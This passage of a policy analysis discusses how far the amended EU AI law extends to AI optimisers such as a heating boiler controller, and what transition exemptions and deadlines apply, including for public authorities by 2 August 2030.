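It is also unclear which optimisers the amended law covers. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for optimisation and other purposes unrelated to safety, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. If an AI adjusts a heating plant's boiler to save fuel, a regulator could argue that a bad setpoint might injure someone, and the company could reply that the SIS would trip the boiler first.

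Systems in use before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private heating company that installs an AI in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet Article 14.
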